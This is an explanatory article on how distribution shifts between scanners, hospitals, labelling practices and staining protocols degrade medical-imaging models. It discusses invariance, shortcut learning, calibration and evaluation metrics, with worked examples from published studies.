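# Natural distribution shifts in medical imaging, driving and speech, and how models are made invariant to them

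## What distribution shift and invariance are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It arises when a hospital buys a different scanner, a car drives into a new city or a speaker has an unfamiliar accent, and it often lowers accuracy even though the task is the same. A model is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same when that change occurs, which would prevent the loss of accuracy.

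Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides, which scanners turn into digital images. For *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, one per patient, on each of five machines. This is an unusually clean example of distribution shift because the tissue, stain and patient were identical each time, so any difference between a model's results came from the scanner. The team tested 13 pathology foundation models, which are large networks that turn tissue images into lists of numbers (representations) for reuse in many tasks, and one network trained on everyday photographs. They trained small classifiers on each network's representations to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers.

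The classifiers ranked patients about equally well on every scanner, but their probabilities changed with the scanner, so a clinic with a fixed cut-off could call the same slide high-risk on one scanner and low-risk on another. Agreement among the five decisions per patient ranged from about 0.4 for the worst pairing of model and task to 0.85 for the best, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Further training can reduce the effect. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that seven such models, after extra training on matched scans, found the same spot of tissue on a different scanner in over 99% of trials, up from between 75% and 98%. The extra training included none of the test's combinations of scanner and stain, but it did include the same tissue and five of the seven scanners.

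### What can change in the data

Write x for the input, such as an image or a sound recording, and y for the correct answer, or label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) describes which inputs occur, p(y) how common each label is, and p(y | x) how probable each label is given the input. Any of them can differ between training and use.

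| What changes | Hospital | Road | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, p(x) | A new scanner gives the same tissue different colours | A system that learned in dry daylight meets rain at dusk | Callers switch from headsets to speakerphones |
| Label frequency, p(y) | A cancer clinic has far more malignant cases than a screening programme | Cyclists are common in one city and rare in another | Drug names fill medical dictation and hardly occur in voice commands |
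| Relation, p(y \| x) | Radiologists at two hospitals grade the same image differently | A right turn at a red light is legal in one country and illegal in another | The same vowel belongs to "pen" in one accent and "pin" in another |

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as its common causes in medicine. Covariate shift would not harm a model that gave the exact p(y | x) for every possible input, but real models have estimated it only where training examples were plentiful, and they extrapolate elsewhere.

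A change in p(y), or prevalence shift, can make a model's probabilities wrong even when the disease looks the same on the scan, so that p(x | y) is unchanged. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays from sick patients and 10% from healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, a patient with the shadow has the disease with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. Where one patient in ten is sick, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, and a model that still outputs 89% is far too high. If staff know the new prevalence, they can correct the probabilities with the same arithmetic. No comparable formula exists when two hospitals disagree about what a label means, so they have to agree on definitions or label the cases again.

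In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) divide shifts in medicine more finely, into population (age, sex, genetics), prevalence, annotation (who labels, and by what rules), manifestation (how a disease alters the anatomy) and acquisition (scanner and protocol). Hospitals rarely differ in only one of these. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) judged all five relevant to mammograms from Duke University, Emory University and the company iCAD. Cancer accounted for 36 of 78 test images at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 masses at iCAD. About 80% of the Duke images came from GE machines, while every Emory image came from a Hologic machine. One radiologist labelled the Duke masses, while several labelled those at each of the other two sites.

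The boundaries between types of shift are not always clear. A new scanner can change the relation between pixels and diagnosis, p(y | x), although many authors class it as covariate shift, which assumes that this relation stays the same. For example, a shade of purple that marks tumour cells on one scanner might mark healthy cells on another. Castro and colleagues account for this change by adding a third variable, the patient's true anatomy, which no one observes directly.

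### Content and nuisance factors

On that view an image is an imperfect measurement of the anatomy, and the imperfections depend on where someone took it. The same idea covers roads and speech. Write a recording as

x = g(z, n)

where z is the content, n stands for the nuisance factors and g is the recording process. Content is what determines the answer: the tissue, the positions of cars and pedestrians, the words. A nuisance factor changes the recording but should not change the answer, as with the scanner model, the angle of the sun or the echo of a room. Which is which depends on the task. An accent is a nuisance for a system that transcribes speech and content for one that guesses where the speaker grew up.

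The split also explains why models fail in ways that ordinary testing misses. If one hospital supplies most of the sick patients, then n predicts the label in the training data, and a model can use traces of the hospital as a shortcut. If the model's output depended on z alone, the mix of scanners or microphones could change without affecting its accuracy. A change in prevalence or labelling rules would still hurt the model, so invariance is only a partial solution.

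Researchers study three sources of change in x, and results for one do not automatically apply to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Natural shifts come from how people collect and record data, so nobody can write down exactly what has changed.

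Unlike natural shifts, synthetic corruptions come from software that applies a known distortion at a known strength. The standard set for images, which *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also uses, has 15 kinds, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately searches for the small change that does the most harm, typically under a limit on its size. In one of the settings Taori and colleagues used, no pixel could change by more than 2 steps out of 255. They tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

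The usage of "natural" varies. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, counts noise as natural when it occurs spontaneously in the place of use. The two usages are compatible if we classify noise by its source, so that grain from a camera at night is natural, while grain that a programmer adds to a clean photograph is synthetic. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) deliberately combines the natural and the synthetic. It describes natural variation with a function G(x, δ), which takes an image x and a setting δ and returns a varied version of the image, and then trains networks against difficult settings of δ.

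### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be a model and T a transformation of its input. The model is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x)

for every input x. Take a classifier that labels a tissue image malignant or benign, and let T be a quarter turn. A slide has no natural "up", so the answer should be the same after the turn.

Now take a model that draws the outline of a tumour. An outline that stayed put while the image turned would be wrong. The right requirement is equivariance:

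f(Tx) = T′f(x)

where T′ is the change in the output that corresponds to T. For an outline on the same pixel grid, T′ is again a quarter turn. For a model that outputs only the tumour's centre as coordinates (a, b), measured from the middle of the image, T′ is the rule that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

One model may need both properties. A tumour outline should rotate with the image but stay the same when the scanner changes. *SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the second property by scanning 480 tissue regions on five machines and comparing the outlines a model drew on matching scans. It used the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas, scaled so that 100 means identical. Without special training, outlines of the same tissue scored about 85 on average and 80 for the worst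 pair of scanners. Other models show little sensitivity to the scanner by a different measure. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, accuracy against reference outlines stayed between 82.9 and 84.6 across five scanners. Equal average accuracy is a weaker property than matching outlines, because a model can make equally many mistakes on two scanners but in different places.

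Invariance alone also doesn't make a model useful. A classifier that answers "benign" to everything satisfies f(Tx) = f(x). Something similar happened in the Stockholm experiment. The network trained on everyday photographs placed scans of the same slide closest together, which looked like robustness, but it placed all the slides close together and was among the worst at matching a slide to its own second scan. Some transformations also change the correct label. Mirroring, for example, turns a "left turn only" sign into its opposite.

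In practice both equations hold only approximately. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) scored each layer of a standard image classifier for equivariance and invariance to small rotations, shifts and changes of size, with a maximum score of 1. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and declined with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to only 0.34 in the deepest layer.

### Why rotations are special

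A symmetry group is a set of reversible transformations in which combining any two gives another member of the set. For example, rotating an image by multiples of a quarter turn forms a symmetry group. Two quarter turns make a half turn, four return the image to its original position, and every turn can be undone by turning the image back.

The structure has a practical payoff. Write R for a quarter turn, take any classifier f, however sensitive to rotation, and average its output over the four positions:

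F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)]

If the input is rotated by a quarter turn, x becomes Rx and the last term becomes f(R⁴x), which equals f(x). The same four numbers appear in a different order, so F is exactly invariant to quarter turns without any training. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry use the same fact inside their layers.

Random noise has no such structure, because adding more of it hides more detail and never restores what was lost. Someone who knew the exact noise values could subtract them, but nobody knows them for a real recording.

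A change of scanner fails for a similar reason. One of the five Stockholm machines magnifies at most 20 times and the others 40 times, and no operation on the coarser images can recover detail the machine never recorded. An accent alters vowels, consonants and rhythm differently from word to word, so it is not even a fixed operation on the sound wave. Speakers with some accents pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, so a listener cannot tell from the sound alone which word they meant.

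The averaging argument doesn't apply to changes like these, so developers must rely on examples or on training objectives that reward stable outputs. Sometimes invariance isn't achievable at all. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, a model can give the answer it would have given in clear air only by luck.

### Detecting a shift

A shift detector compares incoming data with a reference set and raises an alarm when they differ, but it does not change the model's predictions. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (MICCAI 2025), describes a detector that also identifies the type of shift and needs no labels for the new images. It runs one statistical test on the diagnostic model's outputs, which best reveal changes in prevalence, and another on features from a general-purpose image network, which best reveal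 changes in the images themselves. After an alarm, it estimates how common the disease is among the new images and resamples the reference set to match. If the features then agree, it attributes the alarm to prevalence alone. If they still differ, it reports covariate shift and compares the outputs again to determine whether prevalence changed too. With 500 test images (250 examinations for mammography), it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of cases that combined a changed sex ratio with changed prevalence. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. Staff must still recalibrate or retrain the model, or adjust the images, to correct its diagnoses.

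### Measuring the cost

Medical studies mostly report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a model gives two patients with cancer scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three patients without it scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient with cancer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

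If a new scanner halves every score, the order is unchanged and the AUC is still 0.83, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the model now misses both cancers it used to catch. The Stockholm classifiers could therefore look stable by AUC while their decisions changed. AUC also needs enough cases of each kind to be reliable. At iCAD, there were 447 malignant masses and only 2 benign ones, so the AUC depended on how the model scored those two.

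Speech recognition uses the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted when the transcript is aligned with what the speaker said, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn left at the next light" and the transcript reads "now turn left at next flight", the transcript has one insertion, one deletion and one substitution for six spoken words, so the WER is 50%. Lower is better, and the WER can exceed 100% if the transcript has many insertions. It weights all words equally, so dropping the "no" from "no known allergies" counts as much as dropping a "the".

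Either measure means little unless the reader knows where the test data came from. An internal test uses examples that the developers held back from their own collection, while an external test uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training. Moffett and colleagues ran both on a model that classifies the edges of breast masses, a feature radiologists use as a sign of cancer. The model's AUC fell from 0.95 on internal images from Duke to 0.63 on external images from Emory, and a conventional network's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.68.

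Part of that gap may come from the labels, since different radiologists judged the edges and such judgments are partly subjective. Scanning the same slide twice isolates a single difference, which an external test can't do because it measures every difference between two sites at once. A pooled external figure can also hide differences between centres. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a model that predicts a lung-cancer biomarker reached an AUC of 0.870 over 1,484 outside slides, but 0.808 at one centre and 0.772 at another. Those two centres supplied only 76 and 95 slides, so their figures are uncertain, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model would want to know them.

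## Chest X-rays and other scans from a new hospital

Several hospitals have released collections of more than 100,000 chest X-rays each, so researchers can train a model on images from one hospital and test it on images from another. The model outputs a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Accuracy usually falls at a new hospital, but the drop ranges from none to almost total, and the X-ray machine is only one of the causes.

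### What differs between hospitals

X-ray machines differ in the energy, dose and angle of the beam and in how much noise they add. Hospitals also position patients differently. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam enters from behind. Staff X-ray sicker patients in bed with a portable machine, usually from the front. This enlarges the heart's shadow because the heart is farther from the detector, and a model trained on few bedside images could mistake the larger shadow for heart disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compared three collections in which the mix of views varied widely. The beam entered from the front in 38% of test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view and in none of the images from Hanoi.

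Manufacturers' software adjusts the contrast, and hospitals store images at different resolutions and levels of compression. Radiographers place a metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right, and its look and position vary by hospital. These are all nuisance factors, but the patients also differ. Pneumonia is more common and tends to be more severe in a ward for critically ill people than in an outpatient clinic.

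Labelling practice varies too. Radiologists rarely have time to label 100,000 images, so software usually extracts the labels from their written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report with the words "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which one such program labelled as positive for pneumonia. Some hospitals' labels also count as present diseases that the radiologist mentioned only as possible. A model can therefore score worse at a new site even if it detects disease as well as before.

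### X-ray, CT and MRI

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, tried to measure how much of the loss comes from the scanner. They split seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained networks on one manufacturer's scans and tested them on both groups. They ran each experiment ten times.

| Scan | Comparisons | Average change in AUC | Range |
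|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 4 | −0.097 | −0.286 to +0.005 |
| X-ray | 2 | −0.067 | −0.116 to −0.018 |
| CT | 7 | −0.02 | −0.056 to +0.013 |

This order is consistent with how the scanners produce images. CT scanners convert their measurements to a standard scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000, so the same tissue gets similar values on different machines. Ordinary MRI has no such scale. Its contrast depends on settings such as the echo time and repetition time, which govern when the scanner sends pulses and records the signal, so fluid can look dark with some settings and bright with others. X-ray brightness varies with beam energy, dose and the manufacturer's processing.

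The averages are less certain than the explanation. Most of the MRI figure comes from one prostate experiment, in which the score of a network trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505, which is chance, on scans from other manufacturers. Without that experiment, the MRI average would be −0.034. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, so the patients may have differed as well as the manufacturer. Both X-ray comparisons used the same Brazilian dataset. Performance did not fall in three of the 13 comparisons, two on CT and one on MRI.

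### The pneumonia study of 2018

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for radiology work on external data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labeled positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

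The team trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and measured each network's AUC on images from patients outside the training set.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

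The networks did significantly worse on external data in three of five comparisons. Those trained on one hospital lost accuracy at the other but showed no significant loss at Indiana. The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the combined test but 0.815 at Indiana. When the cut-off was set separately for each test set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, this network correctly classified 71% of images without pneumonia in the combined test but only 23% at Indiana.

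The score of 0.815 is the highest at Indiana, even though the fall from 0.931 looks like the worst result in the table. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The 0.931 is suspicious because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when the team tested them separately.

The network could do better on the mixture because the hospital can be identified from the X-ray. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal letters helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

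### A model that sees only the hospital

Suppose a "model" ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai image a score of 1 and every NIH image a score of 0. Let a be the share of positive images that come from Mount Sinai, the high-prevalence hospital, and b the share of negative images that come from NIH. If we draw one positive and one negative image at random, the positive one scores higher with probability ab. The two tie if they come from the same hospital, and the AUC counts a tie as half. Therefore

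AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = ½(a + b)

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images (0.915), and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 negative images (0.799). A model that gives every Mount Sinai image one score and every NIH image a lower one has an AUC equal to the average of these two fractions, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a model on their test set. That is higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital, although the model has no information about anyone's lungs. At Indiana it would give every patient the same score, for an AUC of 0.5.

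The same counts explain the overall AUC of 0.931. About 73% of all positive–negative pairs (a times b) consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. Given its AUC within each hospital, the network could reach 0.931 overall only by ranking nearly all of those pairs correctly, which it could do just by recognising the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team built five training cohorts that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall. The second column below shows the result of the formula above for each cohort, and the last two show the trained networks' measured AUC.

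| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the network did equally well on the mixture of hospitals it was trained on and on the Indiana scans. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the mixture, but its Indiana scores fell. This suggests that using the hospital as a shortcut displaced some learning about the disease itself, though the evidence for that is weaker because the confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap.

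Even images from a single hospital can carry traces of their source that predict disease. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency images, so the type of machine predicted disease. Developers can balance prevalence across sources, as in the middle cohort, or train a network to discard traces of the source, but the team noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

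### Chest drains

Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, causing the lung to collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that detects drains will score well on patients who have already been treated, but may miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warned that such a model could even pass tests on X-rays from other hospitals, because those hospitals use drains too.

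Researchers compare performance on images with and without drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network reached an AUC of 0.940 on NIH images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found that removing images with drains lowered performance on both NIH and Stanford data.

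Pedersen and colleagues also tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. But this is not good evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. Another network produced the drain labels for images without pneumothorax. When the researchers looked at five images themselves, three labelled "no drain" did contain one. Such errors mix the two groups and tend to hide a real difference. By these labels, 63% of images with pneumothorax and 46% of those without showed a drain, so by the formula above, a classifier that detected only drains would have an AUC of just 0.59. The MedCLIP classifier's probabilities were also too extreme in both groups.

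### How well models rank patients elsewhere

Rafferty and Rajan tested transfer between hospitals by training seven network architectures on each of four public collections (NIH, Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and San Juan Hospital in Spain) and testing every network on all four. They used only views with the beam entering from behind, which removed one common source of shift. The results below are for one architecture, DenseNet161, trained on NIH images and averaged over six labels.

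| Measure | NIH | Spain | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.723 | 0.652 | 0.516 |
| Area under precision–recall curve | 0.770 | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.182 |
| F1 | 0.756 | 0.287 | 0.316 | 0.333 |
| Sensitivity | 0.787 | 0.999 | 0.957 | 0.862 |
| Specificity | 0.878 | 0.005 | 0.178 | 0.335 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of images with a finding that the model flags. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged images that have the finding. F1 combines precision and recall at one cut-off, and the area under the precision–recall curve summarises them over all cut-offs. In the study, both F1 and this area fell more often and further than AUC. One reason is that precision, unlike AUC, depends on how common the finding is.

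No architecture was consistently robust, and the paper concluded that the pair of hospitals mattered more than the choice of network. A ResNet101 trained at Stanford scored 0.816 there and 0.880 in Spain, while ResNeXt101, a closely related network, fell from 0.831 to 0.543 on the same move. Each network was trained with only one random seed, so such differences may be due as much to chance as to architecture.

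Chapagai and colleagues also used NIH images for training, and their convolutional network and vision transformer transferred much better. On the eight findings that Stanford also labels, the convolutional network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford. On ten findings, it rose from 0.829 on NIH images to 0.893 in Hanoi. The transformer followed the same pattern. The Stanford and Hanoi test labels were the consensus of several radiologists, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from reports. The comparison shows that near-chance performance at Stanford is avoidable, but it does not isolate the cause, because the two teams also trained their networks differently.

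The labels may explain much of the variation between studies. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues argued in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) that poor transfer between X-ray collections comes from a shift in the labels rather than in the images. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2024) lends this some support. The researchers tested a network trained on mostly inpatient images from Beth Israel Deaconess on 259,361 X-rays of outpatients at Boston's veterans' service, where 93% of patients were men.

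Performance largely held up. AUC was higher than on held-out images from the original hospital for four of 14 findings, including fluid around the lungs (0.920 against 0.894) and pneumothorax (0.868 against 0.813), and fell by less than 0.1 for nine others. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central shadow that contains the heart and great vessels, it fell from 0.727 to 0.519. The team also labelled the veterans' reports with a newer program, keeping the network and images the same. The number of images labelled with an enlarged cardiomediastinum dropped from 33,970 to 7,466, and the AUC for that finding rose to 0.600. The AUC for an enlarged heart rose from 0.753 to 0.862.

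The year of the exam mattered more than the patient's age or sex. From 2020 to 2022, AUC declined for 12 of the 14 findings. The training images dated from 2011 to 2016, so practice may have changed since then, and the pandemic may have changed which patients came in. The team did not test either explanation. A hospital that checks a model only at purchase could miss a later decline.

Performance can fall further when the patients differ more. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained six foundation models and two older networks on X-rays of adults and tested them on children, whose anatomy and diseases differ. Every model lost more than 0.10 in AUC. RAD-DINO, a foundation model pretrained on large collections of chest X-rays, was the most consistent. It scored between 0.92 and 0.93 on adults and 0.79 to 0.80 on children, however much of the network the team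 retrained. Pretraining on medical images did not always prevent a larger drop. BioViL-T, another model built for chest X-rays, fell from 0.81 to 0.39 when the team trained only its final layer. The adult and child images came from different datasets and were labelled differently. Any of three radiologists could mark a disease in an adult training image, but a single radiologist labelled each child's image. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss is due to age.

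### Cut-offs and probabilities

A model that still ranks patients well can make bad decisions at its old cut-off, as with the Stockholm slide classifiers. Chapagai and colleagues used their cut-offs from the NIH data on X-rays from Stanford. The convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 42% to under 1% for fluid in the lungs (oedema) and from 41% to 14% for an enlarged heart, although its AUC was still above 0.82 for both. The transformer detected no oedema. Sensitivity rose for other findings, including from 50% to 70% for the transformer on atelectasis (airless areas of lung).

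Rafferty and Rajan mostly saw the opposite failure. With cut-offs from the training hospital, the DenseNet161 in the table above flagged almost every image in Spain, with a specificity of 0.5%. Since the error can go either way, a hospital can't correct for it in advance with a rule such as lowering the cut-off. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-offs again on a local sample before using the model.

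A model's predicted probabilities can also be wrong at a new hospital. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. Researchers often measure this with a calibration slope, which compares how much the real risk varies with how much the predictions vary. The ideal slope is 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, and a higher one means they are not extreme enough. In the 2018 pneumonia study, slopes ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images to 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images. A network trained on data in which a third of images show pneumonia will greatly overestimate risk at a hospital where one in 80 does.

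MRI and CT models have the same problem. *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* reports calibration slopes for several models that distinguish early cancer of the womb lining from a precancerous condition. The slopes were close to 1 on the training data, 0.67 to 0.91 on internal test data and 0.13 to 0.84 at a second centre. At that centre, the models' Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), were 0.20 to 0.34. The worst of them did worse than predicting 50% for every patient, which would score 0.25. The loss is sometimes smaller. In *Differentiating Fat-Poor Angiomyolipoma from Renal Cell Carcinoma Using Contrast-Enhanced CT*, a model for telling a benign kidney tumour from cancer had an AUC of 0.803 and a Brier score of 0.134 at an external centre, though it was somewhat overconfident.

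### Whether heatmaps reveal the errors

Developers often show a prediction with a saliency map, which is a heatmap of the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. They hope a doctor will notice if the model relied on a metal letter in the corner instead of the lungs. For 303,768 decisions per model, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest, then tested whether this helped to predict which decisions were wrong.

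The heatmap measure added little to an error detector built from the model's own confidence, which was measured by the output's distance from the cut-off and the agreement between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. Adding the heatmap measure never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for the convolutional network. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so the rule fitted at NIH shifted the error predictions in the wrong direction in Hanoi.

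The mathematics of the convolutional network helps to explain the result. The network computes evidence for a finding at each position on a grid, averages it and adds a constant to get its score. If M(u, v) is the evidence at position (u, v), the grid has H rows and W columns, z is the score and c is the constant, then

Σ M(u, v) = HW(z − c)

The heatmap shows the positive part of M, which marks where the evidence for the score lies. It cannot be used to check whether that evidence is correct, because a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the heatmap highlights the chest just as it would for a true case.

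The convolutional network's confidence was a more useful signal than its heatmaps. In Hanoi, 57% of its positive flags were wrong. Keeping only the half of the flags it was most confident about reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50%. The study summarized each heatmap with a single measure and did not test how radiologists would read the maps, so a doctor might still find useful information in them that the measure missed.

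## Tissue slides from different laboratories and scanners

A pathology scanner images a slice of tissue that laboratory staff have preserved, cut and dyed. Laboratories do each of these steps differently, so the images carry even more traces of their source than X-rays, which image the patient directly. Pathology foundation models pick up these traces, which can affect a diagnosis.

### From surgery to digital image

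After a surgeon removes the tissue, staff fix it, usually in formalin, to stop it from decaying. They embed it in paraffin wax, cut it into thin sections, mount them on glass, dye them, cover them and scan them. Fixation can alter the microscopic structure of the tissue, according to *Whole Slide Imaging and Its Applications to Histopathological Studies of Liver Disorders*, so tissue from different laboratories can differ before anyone cuts it into sections.

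Laboratories usually cut sections 2 to 5 micrometres (µm) thick. *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* (Shah, Polónia and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of thickness using normal thyroid tissue from 16 patients, cut at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm. To isolate this effect, one technician cut every section on the same machine, and the team stained them all in one batch and used a single scanner. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier, with less distinct edges around the cell nuclei. Their colour also changed, because they lost proportionally more green and blue light than red. The measured area of the nuclei grew with thickness up to 4 µm, probably because a thicker section is more likely to include the widest part of a nucleus. Large nuclei are a sign of cancer, so a model could mistake a thick section for a more abnormal one.

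Most laboratories stain tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most other material pink. The result depends on the recipe, the time in each dye and the day. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes an experiment on identical tissue in which the ratio of the two dyes differed by 0.47% on average between slides stained on the same day and by 8.32% between slides stained on different days. It also describes a program that correctly identified 62% of cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, and 97% after its developers corrected for the stain. *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis is adversely affected* (Shaker, Sardana and colleagues, 2022) links lower accuracy to older stained slides and older wax blocks.

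Scanners also add differences in colour and sharpness (*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, 2021), and each manufacturer uses its own optics, compression and image-processing software. At their highest resolution settings, seven common scanners record pixels between 0.22 and 0.26 µm wide, so a nucleus 10 µm across spans about 45 pixels on the finest scanner and 38 on the coarsest.

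### Separating the stain from the scanner

Those seven scanners come from PLISM, a dataset of the same tissue recorded under many conditions. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024), in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, put small samples of 46 human tissues on each slide. They tried 64 versions of the H&E stain and chose 13. These were their laboratory's routine version and, for each type of haematoxylin, the versions with the strongest and weakest contrast between the two dyes. Two of the 13 left the tissue in haematoxylin for about 24 hours, which no clinic would do, to provide extreme colours. Scanning the 13 slides on seven machines gave 91 digital slides. The team aligned these and cut them into small square patches, so that each of 3,417 locations appears under all 91 conditions. A second part of the dataset adds photographs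 from six smartphones mounted on a microscope.

Comparisons between scanners use the same physical section, as in the Stockholm experiment, but comparisons between stains are less controlled. A single section can't be stained in 13 ways, so the team used neighbouring sections from the same blocks, which contain similar tissue but not exactly the same cells. After alignment, matching landmarks on these sections were still typically 43 µm apart, more than a third of the width of a patch.

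In the part of PLISM that includes smartphones, hue varied more with the device than with the stain, while saturation and brightness varied more with the stain. Smartphones differed from scanners in hue more than scanners differed from each other, so changing only the scanner probably affects hue less.

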